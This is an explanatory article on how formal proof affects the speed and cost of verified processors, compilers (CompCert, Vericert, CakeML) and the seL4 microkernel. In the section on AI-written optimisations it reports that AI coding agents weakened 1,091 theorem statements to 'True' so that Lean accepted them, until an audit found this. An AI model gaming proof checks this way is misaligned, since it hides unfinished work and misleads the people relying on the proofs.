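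Researchers have recently begun using AI in this work, mainly by having language models draft properties from a design's documents and code, which a model checker then tries to prove. This can reduce the writing, but it doesn't remove the weakness that let three bugs past Intel's proofs, which is that a property can be true and still be too weak or out of date. Using AI to suggest invariants is safer because the tool rejects any invariant that some clock tick can break, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the proof unsound. It would also help with a task that Kaivola and colleagues called one of the two hardest parts of their job.

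### Processors designed to be proved whole

Academic teams have mostly designed processors so that one theorem could cover the whole machine. FM9001, which Computational Logic proved correct down to its gates, had no pipeline, cache or floating-point unit. Intel's 486, released in 1989, had all three and used 1.2 million transistors. The Pentium of 1993 used 3.1 million, and the lookup circuit for its division table alone had more transistor sites than the entire 6502 processor of 1975.

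VAMP, from Saarland University in Germany, closed much of this feature gap in 2003. It executed instructions out of order and had caches, interrupts and a floating-point unit that followed the IEEE standard. The team proved the design correct in the proof assistant PVS and ran it on a programmable chip, which engineers can rewire. Such chips then typically ran at tens of megahertz, while Intel was selling Pentium 4s at about 3 gigahertz.

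In 2017, researchers at MIT published Kami, a framework they used to verify multicore processors. They proved in Rocq that pipelined cores with their own caches behave like simple cores that execute one instruction at a time and share a single memory. The proof holds for any number of cores. Each module is proved separately, so a designer who replaces one module has to redo only that module's proof.

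Silver, published in 2019, was a simpler processor than VAMP and at first had no pipeline. Its designers built it to run programs compiled with the verified CakeML compiler, so that a theorem about a program's source code would extend through the compiler to the processor's Verilog. Like the Computational Logic stack of 1989, it gave up speed for an unbroken chain of proof, but it could run programs written in a much more practical language.

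The difference in clock rates does not measure how much proof slows a processor, because a programmable chip slows any design, verified or not, and a university team doesn't have 500 engineers to tune its circuits. As with the early kernels, nobody seems to have built a matching version without the compromises made for proof, so the run-time gap is unknown. VAMP showed by 2003 that a complete proof could cover out-of-order execution, one of the main sources of modern speed, though these projects' processors lacked most of the other features of a commercial chip.

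### Translating C into circuits

Engineers can also generate a circuit from a C program instead of designing it by hand. High-level synthesis tools translate the program into Verilog, usually to make an accelerator for one task. When researchers tested three commercial tools on random programs, the tools mistranslated 2.5% of them on average. A proof that the translator is correct covers every circuit it produces, so engineers don't need a new proof for each one. As in any verified compiler, though, each optimisation makes the translator more work to prove correct.

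The slowdown was large at first. Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, presented Vericert, which extends the verified C compiler CompCert and uses a formal model of Verilog by two of Silver's developers. On PolyBench/C, a set of numerical programs, its circuits took 27 times as long as those of LegUp, an unverified optimising tool. Without division, they took about twice as long. Vericert's circuits were only 1.1 times as large as LegUp's. Vericert also could not handle floating-point numbers, global variables or recursive functions.

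Vericert produced slow hardware because it lacked optimisations. The hardware performed one operation per clock cycle, although the point of custom hardware is to do many at once, and it had no efficient divider that spread the work over several cycles. Putting more operations into each cycle is easy, but each cycle must then be long enough for the longest chain of operations to finish. A good translator must group operations so that every chain finishes in time.

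Herklotz and Wickerson (2024), in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, added a hyperblock scheduler without proving it correct. Instead, they used translation validation: for each program, the scheduler proposes a grouping, and a checker proved correct in Rocq compares the program before and after. The scheduler can use any technique that makes the circuit faster, because the checker rejects wrong results. The comparison was hard to keep manageable for programs with many branches, since an earlier verified checker had to build a tree of every possible path, which could grow exponentially.

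Scheduling made Vericert's circuits 2.1 times as fast. This does not show that the earlier factor-of-two gap for programs without division has closed, because the 2024 paper compares Vericert with a different unverified tool, Bambu. In that comparison, Vericert is competitive when Bambu uses a similar set of optimisations. A customer would presumably switch on all of Bambu's optimisations, and the gap would then be larger. Vericert's guarantee also ends at the Verilog, so the user still has to trust the separate tool that turns the Verilog into gates and makes the operations run in parallel.

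## Verified compilers from CompCert to 2026

CompCert, the C compiler that Vericert extends, has one of the longest records of performance measurements of any verified system. People have compared the speed of its compiled code with that of code from GCC, a standard unverified compiler, since the 2000s. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, started work on CompCert around 2005 and released it in March 2008, intending it for flight controls and similar software. Developers of such software may prove their C source correct, but a compiler can still miscompile it, meaning that it translates correct source into a faulty program. Checking the source cannot reveal such a fault.

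### What CompCert proves

The theorem guarantees that if CompCert compiles any C program without reporting an error, the compiled code behaves only in ways the source allows. The CompCert manual defines behaviour as roughly what the outside world can see: input and output, accesses to variables marked "volatile" (often hardware devices), and whether and how the program stops. Where C leaves a choice open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, the compiler may pick any permitted option.

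The guarantee does not apply when the source program does something C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. CompCert can therefore delete a division whose result is never used, even if the compiled program then keeps running where the source program would have failed. CompCert may also reject a program, and a compiler that rejected every program would still satisfy the theorem, as Leroy (2009) points out in *A formally verified compiler back-end*.

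CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover running time or memory use, so slow code never violates it. *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (2026) argues that users treat very slow code as a compiler bug, and proposes proving bounds on performance as well. For now, people have to measure the speed of CompCert's output.

### How the team divided the proof

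CompCert translates C into assembly code in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each closer to the machine than the last. The team wrote exact rules for what each instruction in every language does to registers and memory. They also proved a simulation for every pass, which means that if the programs before and after the pass are in matching states and the first takes a step, the second can follow and reach a matching state again. By induction, the two programs match for the whole run, however long it is. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, and a developer who adds a pass does not have to redo the other proofs.

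Register allocation was harder to handle this way. The early passes treat the processor as having unlimited registers, but a PowerPC chip has only 32 for integers, so many variables have to share. Two variables cannot share a register if the program still needs one of them when it sets the other. Suppose a program reads a and b, calculates c = a + b and prints c. It needs separate registers for a and b, but c can reuse a's register because nothing uses a again.

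To assign variables to registers, a compiler can build a graph in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two variables that cannot share a register. It then colours the points, with one colour per register, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding the best colouring of a large graph is generally intractable, so compilers use elaborate heuristics, which would be hard to prove correct.

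Leroy left the solver unproved and instead proved a small checker correct in Rocq. The solver proposes a colouring, and the checker rejects it if both ends of any line have the same colour or if any variable has the wrong kind of register. A bug in the solver can make the compiled code slow or stop the compilation, but the checker prevents it from producing wrong code. When a value doesn't fit in a register, the allocator puts it in memory.

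The back-end, which covers the later passes, took about two person-years and 37,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler itself made up 14% of those lines, so the specifications and proofs were about six times as long as the code. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the first complete version of CompCert at 42,000 lines and about three person-years, over five years. Extensions could reuse much of this work. Because 76% of the original back-end lines did not depend on the processor, Leroy's group moved the back-end from PowerPC to ARM in three weeks, then spent another three tidying up.

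### Speed against GCC

GCC's optimisation level 0 switches off nearly all optimisation, level 1 applies the basic techniques, level 2 is common for released software, and level 3 is more aggressive. Leroy's first published comparison used 17 small programs. The CompCert website later gave figures for another PowerPC machine, and the current manual gives a figure for 64-bit ARM. The newest measurement, by Wang and colleagues, covers 29 small programs on an ordinary desktop processor.

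| Measurement | Processor | GCC version | Gap at level 1 | Gap at level 2 | Gap at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy | PowerPC G5 | 4.0.1 | 7% | 12% | not given |
| CompCert website | IBM Power7 | 4 | about 10% | 15% | 20% |
| CompCert manual | ARM Cortex-A72 | 11 | about 10% | not given | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | AMD Ryzen 9 | 15.2 | not given | 26% | not given |

Code compiled by CompCert ran at about 90% of the speed of code compiled by GCC 4 (first released in 2005) at optimization level 1 on PowerPC, and at about 90% of the speed of code compiled by GCC 11 (2021) at the same level on ARM. The processor and the mix of test programs both changed between the two measurements, and either change could hide a shift of several percentage points in the gap. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the gap stayed at 10% as both compilers improved.

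Level 1 is also the easiest GCC optimisation level for CompCert to match. GCC reserves many of its more ambitious optimisations for levels 2 and 3, for which the manual has no figure. The gap could therefore be growing at the settings most people use even if it is steady at level 1.

The 26% gap that Wang and colleagues measured at level 2 is about twice the PowerPC figure, which suggests growth, but the difference in processors again complicates the comparison. Intel and AMD chips can read a number from memory and add it to a register in one instruction. CompCert uses two because its designers had simpler processors in mind. Testing whether the gap has grown would require running current versions of both compilers at levels 2 and 3 on the sort of machine used in 2009.

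The gap also varies widely from program to program. Wang and colleagues timed six larger programs from the SPEC benchmark collection, but only once each, so their figures are provisional. The gap was 1% for the database SQLite, 39% for the compression program Zstd and 119% for a simulation of particle transport. CompCert has long been weak on numerical code, which spends most of its time in loops, because it lacks loop optimisations.

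According to the CompCert project's release notes, version 3.15 (December 2024) made the analysis of possible values more precise, version 3.16 (September 2025) improved 64-bit integer arithmetic, and version 3.17 (February 2026) mostly fixed minor bugs. According to the manual, CompCert still does not perform loop optimisations.

### Moving a calculation out of a loop

Researchers at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, maintain a faster variant called Chamois CompCert. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, describe one of its loop optimisations, using a matrix program whose innermost loop runs over k:

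C[i][j] = C[i][j] + alpha × A[i][k] × A[j][k]

The memory address of C[i][j] depends on i and j but not on k, so it stays the same throughout the loop. The official CompCert still recalculates it on every iteration, while an optimising compiler would calculate it once, before the loop starts. Moving instructions out of a loop can be dangerous, however. If the loop runs zero times, a moved instruction that reads memory might crash a program that would otherwise never have executed it.

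Monniaux and Six avoid the danger by splitting the job into two passes. The first pass only copies code. It turns "while the condition holds, do the body" into "if the condition holds, do the body once, and then, while the condition holds, do the body". An unproved program makes the copies and supplies a map from each instruction in the new program to its original. A proved checker confirms that each copy matches its original and is followed by copies of the instructions that follow the original. At every step, the two programs have the same values in registers and memory and differ only in their position in the code, which the map links.

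The second pass removes repeated calculations. An unproved analysis attaches equations to each point in the program, for instance that register 5 holds the address of row i of C. A proved checker then confirms that there are no equations at the start of the function, and that if the equations before an instruction hold, the equations after it hold too. By induction, each equation is true whenever the program reaches the point it is attached to.

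In the matrix program, the copied first iteration puts the address in register 5, and nothing in the loop changes it. The compiler can therefore replace the calculation inside the loop with a copy from register 5, and a later pass deletes the copy if it is no longer needed. The official CompCert does not make this replacement because its version of the analysis discards its equations wherever two paths through the program meet, including at the top of a loop. The equations are invariants, like those in Intel's proofs, but a program finds them automatically.

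The second pass takes about 2,700 lines, plus 1,500 for a library that handles sets. The only new thing to trust is a hash table that the library uses to store sets efficiently. An alternative group of optimisations for CompCert, which uses a standard but more complicated representation of programs, takes about 53,000 lines.

Monniaux and Six tested the optimisation on a Cortex-A53, a simple ARM processor found in the Raspberry Pi 3. It reduced the number of cycles the programs took by 16% on average. They still took 10% more cycles on average than when compiled with GCC 8.3 at optimisation level 2, with a range from 23% fewer to 87% more. The two averages imply that the gap to GCC was about 31% without the optimisation. For the matrix program above, the gap fell from 43% to 26%. On three other processors, the average gap with the optimisation was 8%, 21% and 29%.

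These results somewhat overstate the optimisation's benefit, since most of the test programs were short numerical loops, where it helps most. It saved only 1% of the cycles in picosat, a larger program that solves logic puzzles, whereas GCC saved 28%. The comparison also slightly understated GCC's performance, because Monniaux and Six stopped it from fusing a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. Fusing them changes the rounding, which CompCert's proof does not allow.

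Two years later, Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues (2023) presented the same averages and ranges in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*. They had meanwhile worked on further loop optimisations, including one that replaces multiplications with repeated additions and another that moves writes to memory out of loops. The 10% figure does not measure the effect of these optimisations.

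All of this relies on proving a checker instead of the optimiser, and there is some evidence of how much labour that saves. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), AI coding agents built the same optimisations both ways. Proving an optimisation correct took between 7.6 and 19.9 times as much active time as making it produce a certificate for a checker. However, certificates slow compilation, because the compiler has to check one every time it runs. For simple optimisations, the check took longer than the optimisation itself.

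### Aircraft and reactors

Airbus's baseline was different because it compiled its code without optimisation. The rules for the most critical flight software require the manufacturer to show that the machine code corresponds to the source, and Airbus could not inspect how the compiler it had bought worked. But its flight-control programs consist of thousands of copies of a small set of building blocks, such as additions, filters and delays. With optimisation off, the compiler translates each block into one of a few fixed patterns, so engineers can verify the patterns and then confirm that the program contains nothing else.

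This makes the code slow, because every block reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. Adding two numbers takes four instructions: two reads, the addition and a write. CompCert can often keep all three values in registers, which leaves only the addition. Since CompCert's translation is proved to preserve the program's behaviour, Airbus could hope to use optimised code without inspecting it pattern by pattern.

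Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues compared worst-case execution times for about 2,500 files in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*. A tool calculates these upper bounds on running time from the machine code and a model of the processor. Flight software must always finish on time, so the bound matters more to Airbus than the average. CompCert's code had a bound 12.0% lower than the unoptimised code that Airbus was prepared to fly. Full optimisation with the existing compiler lowered the bound by 18.4%, so CompCert's bound was about 8% higher than that of the fully optimised code.

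In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012), Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues repeated the trial on about 3,600 files, equivalent to a complete flight-control program. The bound fell by an average of 10.6% per task. The slowest modules improved by only 3.8%, mainly because they spend much of their time communicating with hardware, which no compiler can speed up.

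Regulators took much longer to accept CompCert. AbsInt, the German company that sells it, says in *Formally verified compilation* that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the compiler for a nuclear project in 2017. MTU reported that processor load was about 28% lower than with its conventional compiler. In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time a manufacturer of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for its choice of compiler. Proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code, much as proofs about circuits replaced tests at Intel.

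Framatome, which builds safety systems for nuclear power stations, found a case in which CompCert generated needlessly slow code. Framatome's programs move many signals between data structures, and CompCert copied each small structure separately. CompCert's optimisations could not change these copies, and an unproved part of the compiler turned them into machine instructions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes new passes for Chamois CompCert that merge neighbouring copies and move more bytes at a time.

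On 82 processors running a real safety system, the functions that bring signals in ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables so that more copies were next to each other raised this to 1.90. The speed-up applies only to those functions, and Framatome has not yet put the new compiler into its product. Proved code now does most of what the unproved part did, so the code became faster while the trusted computing base shrank.

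### What random testing found

The case for accepting CompCert's slower code depends on how often other compilers make mistakes. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs. Testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. In two and a half years, Csmith's developers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system on which the Clang compiler is built. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts after about six years of processor time.

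CompCert has had bugs outside the parts that are proved correct. About a tenth of its algorithms have no proof, including some early simplifications of the source and the final assembling and linking. Monniaux and Boulmé note in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) that some of the bugs could silently produce wrong code. In one case, CompCert printed a rarely used instruction incorrectly in the assembly file. In another, the formal specification of two instructions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers.

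John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later tested CompCert again because it had gained function inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the function. Leroy had expected inlining to be very hard to add because it changes a program's structure so much. Regehr ran a million random programs through version 2.0 without inlining and another million through version 2.1 with plenty of inlining. He found no CompCert miscompilations in either run.

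GCC and Clang did almost as well with optimisation off. GCC miscompiled one program in the first million and none in the second, and Clang showed no bugs in either run. A cautious engineer could therefore use unoptimised GCC, but its code takes about twice as long to run as CompCert's. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on.

Most people would accept a few miscompilations per million random programs in exchange for code that runs 10% to 25% faster, since bugs in their own source are a far greater danger. A verified compiler is more attractive to a company that would otherwise have to inspect the machine code or switch optimisation off. This fits where verified compilers have been adopted, which is almost entirely in aircraft, power stations and similar systems.

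### seL4 and CakeML

The verified microkernel seL4 seems like an obvious use for a verified compiler, since a theorem about its C code applies to the machine code only if the compilation is correct. Monniaux and Six report that someone adapted seL4 for CompCert but that the result was "too slow". They don't say how much slower it was. The seL4 project kept GCC and checks its output instead.

CakeML compiles a dialect of ML, a family of languages in which programs mostly build new data instead of changing existing data. Its proof covers the bytes of the machine code, whereas CompCert's stops at assembly, so CakeML's users don't have to trust an assembler. CakeML's developers also compiled the compiler with itself inside a proof assistant, which gave them a proof that the resulting executable is correct. CompCert's users have to trust the unverified OCaml compiler that builds CompCert.

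The natural baselines for CakeML's speed are OCaml's native compiler and MLton, two unverified compilers tuned over decades. Both remove repeated calculations, an optimisation that CakeML lacked when Monniaux and Six surveyed the field in 2021. This is a reason to expect slower code from CakeML, but it doesn't show how much slower. ML programs spend much of their time allocating and reclaiming memory, so the design of the memory manager may well matter more than the missing optimisation.

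### Optimisations written by AI agents

Wang and colleagues ported the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks in 2026, with one expert directing AI coding agents. The agents had an easier task than Leroy's team because they could follow existing definitions and proofs. They still made serious mistakes. A first audit found that they had reduced the statements of 1,091 theorems to "True", which Lean would have accepted without an error. The agents repaired these theorems and then completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

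The team then gave a model, GPT-6-astra, 24 hours of working time to make the compiler's output faster without breaking the main theorem. It designed, wrote and proved three new optimisations, including loop unrolling, which copies the body of a loop so that other passes can simplify successive iterations together. The 29 small test programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. That would cut the gap with GCC 15.2 from the 26% measured earlier to about 11%. With the same working time on the Rocq version, the model reduced running time by 2.3% and added no new proved optimisations. The team ran only one trial in each language, so the difference may not be due to Lean.

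The agent could see the test programs while it worked, so other programs may benefit less. The saving was 6.9% on inputs from the SPEC collection, which the agent could also use. The Lean version took about twice as long as the original to compile programs before the agent started, and it still does.

A second model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, changed only 136 lines of the Lean version, adjusting the rules that decide which functions to inline and how to arrange the code. It added no new proved optimisation. The changes saved 5.0% on the small programs and 8.9% on the SPEC inputs, where it beat GPT-6-astra. The existing proofs hold whichever functions the compiler inlines, so better choices need hardly any new proof. At least part of CompCert's gap to GCC therefore seems to come from a lack of tuning, since GCC's much larger group of developers has been tuning it for decades.

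## Verified kernels from seL4 to 2026

Kit, the first kernel with a complete proof of its code, had only about 300 machine instructions. In July 2009, a team at NICTA, a research institute in Sydney, completed a proof of functional correctness for seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, which programmers had been tuning for speed since 1993. The team wanted seL4 to be at most 10% slower than the fastest unverified L4 kernel.

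### Building the kernel and its proof

Kernel programmers usually start from the details of the hardware, because that is where they find speed, while proof experts prefer a simple model that hides those details. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a compromise in which the team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions. They connected it to a simulated processor and ran ordinary programs on it, so they could correct the design before anyone wrote C. A tool also translated the prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle, where it became the executable specification, an exact description of how the kernel does each job.

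The team also wrote an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel call does but not how. They then wrote the C code by hand in about two person-months. Generating it from the Haskell would have made the proof easier but left few opportunities to tune the code.

All three descriptions include the scheduler, which chooses the thread (running program) that gets the processor next. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any ready thread, or none. In the executable specification, the kernel searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

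The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, provided the hardware and the unproved code behave as assumed. Researchers at UCLA had attempted a similar chain of proofs in the 1970s.

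About 80% of the work on the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification, went into invariants. The team proved more than 150, and every kernel call must preserve all of them. One requires neighbouring items in a doubly linked list to point to each other. Adding an item briefly breaks this invariant, so the proof must show that the code restores it. The proof must also show that no other part of the kernel can damage the list by writing through a stray pointer.

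Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the main work on its proof began. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### Design choices made for the proof

seL4's proof covers only a single core, where two kernel calls can never interleave. The unverified multicore version uses one lock to let only one core run kernel code at a time. This is simple, but the other cores may have to wait.

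Even on a single core, a device can interrupt the kernel halfway through a call. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts mostly off. During long operations, such as deleting an object, it checks at a few chosen points whether a device is waiting. If so, it saves its progress, handles the device and restarts the operation. Everywhere else, the proof can treat a kernel call as one unbroken step. This design also makes the average call faster, which is why L4 kernels had traditionally used it.

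The need for a proof lengthened seL4's worst-case interrupt response time. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that a device on the team's ARM board might have to wait up to 481 microseconds by calculation, although the longest observed wait was 95. With the same tools, the team calculated 41 microseconds for QNX, a commercial system that allows interruptions throughout its kernel. They estimated that seL4 could reach about 60 if it did not need a proof, which would mean that the proof made the guaranteed response time about eight times as long. The team could have added more interruption points, but each would have required further invariants, most of them hard to prove.

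Memory management is largely outside the kernel. Applications hold the free memory and call the kernel to turn pieces of it into the objects they need. The proof must show that these pieces don't overlap and that nothing still refers to memory the kernel is about to reuse, but it doesn't have to cover any policy for allocating memory. Most kernel calls allocate no memory, so they can't fail for lack of it.

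Application programmers have a harder job on seL4 because they have to manage all the machine's memory, including the kernel's own. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems". They blame its low-level interface for its slow uptake and for companies apparently abandoning several projects after a few years.

The proof required the programmers to avoid only a few C features, such as pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers. Unlike UCLA's tool, the seL4 team's formal model of C included pointers and arithmetic on addresses. The team also wrote a tool that generated both C code for packing several small values into one word and a proof that the code was correct. On ARM, this code was smaller and faster than what GCC produced from C's built-in feature for the same job.

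### The fast path

Most messages on a microkernel are short and go to a program that is already waiting for them. L4 kernels handle this case with a fast path, a hand-tuned shortcut through the kernel. seL4's fast path first checks that the receiver is waiting and has high enough priority, and that the message fits in the processor's registers and transfers no access rights. If any check fails, the kernel uses its general code instead. Sending a message took 220 cycles with the fast path in 2014, compared with 1,522 through the general code.

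The 2009 proof did not yet cover the fast path, so the speed that Klein and colleagues reported that year, 224 cycles per message, came from unverified code. They compared it with OKL4, another L4 kernel, running on the same ARM board with a fast path in hand-written assembly.

| Kernel | Cycles per one-way message | Gap to OKL4 |
|---|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1, assembly fast path | 206 | baseline |
| seL4 in 2009, fast path without proof | 224 | 9% |
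| seL4 after the proof exposed bugs in the fast path | 259 | 26% |
| seL4 in 2014, fast path with proof | 227 | 10% |
| seL4's best version without proof by 2014 | 188 | −9% |

To verify the fast path, the team proved that it always has the same effect as the general code. This was hard mainly because the two do things in a different order. When a server replies to one client and then waits for the next, the general code completes the reply before it checks the server's right to wait, but the fast path does all the checks first. The team therefore had to prove that the reply could not change the result of the later check. One experienced engineer needed about five months and 5,913 lines of proof for 287 lines of C.

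The attempt exposed a few bugs in rare cases. Part of the fast path's original speed had come from omitting checks it needed, and adding them slowed it to 259 cycles. Further tuning brought the verified version down to 227 cycles, which just about met the 10% goal against OKL4.

The 227-cycle version is 21% slower than the 188-cycle one. This compares the same kernel with and without a finished proof, which is close to a measurement that nobody made for the early kernels. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but many of its optimisations were small and specific to one processor, and they doubted that every one would justify a new proof. A local optimisation that took a day to write typically took two or three days to verify. In one case, an invariant from the proof showed that a 20-line change could be reduced to a single line.

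### Checking what GCC produces

The 2009 theorem covered the kernel only down to its C code. CompCert's theorem would not have extended it to the machine code, because seL4 deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard, for example by turning integers into pointers. The team instead used translation validation on the kernel binary that GCC produced.

A tool first works out what the machine code of each function in the compiled kernel does, using a formal model of ARM's instructions that researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Other tools convert this result and the meaning of the original C function into graphs that link each operation to the possible next ones. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the machine code does only what the C function allows.

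A function without loops needs one comparison. For a loop, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be lined up, then proves by induction that they match each time they reach those points. The solvers can use invariants from the earlier proof, so they can handle code that breaks the C standard. A general-purpose checker would usually fail on such code.

GCC's optimisations make the matching harder. At level 2, GCC inlines more functions and unrolls some loops, so one pass through a loop in the machine code corresponds to several in C. In 2014, the check succeeded at level 1 for every function covered by the original proof, except those that control the hardware directly. At level 2, it succeeded for 214 of 266. Compiling at level 1 slowed the general message code by 15% to 17% and the fast path by 38%.

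The check failed on the fast path at both levels because that code included hardware instructions missing from the ARM model. The 227-cycle figure came from level 2, but at level 1 the average was about 314 cycles, 52% more than OKL4. In 2014, no proof extended to the machine code that achieved the advertised speed.

The binary check took about two person-years. It found no real compiler bugs, only small differences between GCC's interpretation of C and the proof's.

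### The claim to be the world's fastest

seL4's performance page claims that the kernel now outperforms any other microkernel by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks. The project's table of 17 November 2026 gives times only for seL4. Adding its figures for a call and the reply gives these round trips:

| Processor | Standard seL4, cycles | Mixed-criticality seL4, cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A9, 32-bit | 726 | 741 |
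| Arm Cortex-A57, 64-bit | 850 | 885 |
| Intel Haswell, 64-bit | 1,443 | 1,452 |
| Intel Skylake, 64-bit, no Meltdown protection | 1,338 | 1,432 |
| SiFive U54, 64-bit RISC-V | 1,495 | 1,569 |

The mixed-criticality version also limits how much processor time each program can use, so that an unimportant program cannot starve a vital one. This makes a round trip take 1% to 7% longer.

These figures are no better than seL4's older ones. *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives 316 cycles each way on a Cortex-A9 in 2013, or 632 for a round trip, against 726 now. *Security Is No Excuse for Poor Performance!* (Heiser, 2022) gives 760 cycles for a round trip on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, little more than half of today's Skylake figure. The sender in the 2026 tests has its floating-point unit switched on, which may add work, and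 the older tests may have used other settings too. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the kernel has become slower, but the figures don't show that it has become faster since 2013 either.

Heiser argued on the project's mailing list that people might not believe his team's measurements of rival kernels, and that rivals could publish their own. A user named Leo replied that people had at least as much reason to doubt a claim made without any comparison.

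The best outside evidence comes from *SkyBridge* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a faster way for microkernels to pass messages. The researchers were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to make seL4 look good. They measured round trips of 986 cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC (another L4 kernel) and 8,157 on Zircon (the core of Google's Fuchsia system). seL4 thus took 64% fewer cycles than Fiasco.OC and 88% fewer than Zircon.

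A 2020 study led by Jinyu Gu found seL4 2.1 times as fast as Fiasco.OC and 5.6 times as fast as Zircon. It is only partly an independent check on the other study, because Haibo Chen co-wrote both.

Fiasco.OC's developers now call their kernel L4Re and publish their own measurements. L4Re's *Performance Overview* gives 691 cycles for a message between address spaces on a Cortex-A53. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, gives 225 cycles for seL4 on the same type of core in 2017, which makes seL4 about three times as fast. The two teams used different boards and test programs, but each measured its own kernel, and the ratio is close to the 2.8 that Mi and colleagues measured.

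seL4 was therefore clearly faster than two well-known unverified microkernels, and the proof did not prevent this. "World's fastest" is harder to establish. The independent studies covered few rivals, and commercial licences can restrict what researchers publish. Heiser and colleagues, for example, tested one commercial system that its licence did not allow them to name. The comparison also says little about the cost of proof, because Fiasco.OC and Zircon differ from seL4 in much more than lacking one.

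### Labour and dollars per line

Designing, writing and testing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 9 spent on general tools and 11 on seL4 itself. The two refinement proofs came to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. The CompCert compiler needed about six lines of specification and proof per line of code. The difference seems to come largely from the invariants, because every part of a kernel can affect the same data, whereas each pass of a compiler is fairly separate.

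The team estimated that they could verify a similar new kernel with 6 person-years of proof. Including the kernel itself, the total would be 8, twice what a standard formula predicts for ordinary development of a system that size. seL4's developers have also estimated costs in dollars:

| Kernel | Dollars per line of code |
|---|---|
| L4 Pistachio, an ordinary microkernel | 100–150 |
| A second kernel verified by seL4's methods | 127 |
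| seL4, including its proof | 362–400 |
| INTEGRITY, a conventionally certified kernel | 1,000 |

The figure of 127 is a forecast. The figure for INTEGRITY matches an industry rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of an international security standard, and doesn't appear to come from its maker's accounts. The 2009 paper gave that rule as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. The 2014 paper corrected it to $1,000 per line and called the earlier number "an embarrassing typo". At $362 per line, seL4 cost about $3 million.

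By these estimates, a verified kernel costs roughly three to four times as much as an ordinary one and less than half as much as a certified one. The comparison with the certified kernel, INTEGRITY, is weaker because its certification covered the separation of data between programs, a narrower property than functional correctness, and because a customer required to have a certificate can't simply accept a proof instead.

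Once a functional correctness proof exists, some further proofs take much less work. Proving integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, took only 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the abstract specification instead of the C code. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, mostly because the abstract specification left some choices open, and those choices could carry information from one program to another.

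Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work to verify. The team once changed less than 5% of the code to make replies more efficient. This broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to verify, 17% of the original effort. A new way of managing the scheduler's queues, which shortened the worst-case delay, took nine person-months. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines by 2014 and more than a million by 2022.

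### Proof coverage in 2026

Most of this growth has gone into closing the feature gap. In 2009, seL4 had a proof for one type of 32-bit Arm processor. The kernel now has proofs for four architectures, though not all to the same depth (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026).

| Architecture | Proof of the C code | Security proofs | Check of the machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
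| 32-bit Arm | 2009 | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | 2018 | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | 2020 | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | 2024 | in progress | no |

Each architecture also has many possible configurations. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the project, counted proofs for 18 of 32 configurations. The foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the proofs covers the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. On ordinary Intel and AMD machines, seL4 has a proof about its C code but no security proofs, and users have to trust the compiler.

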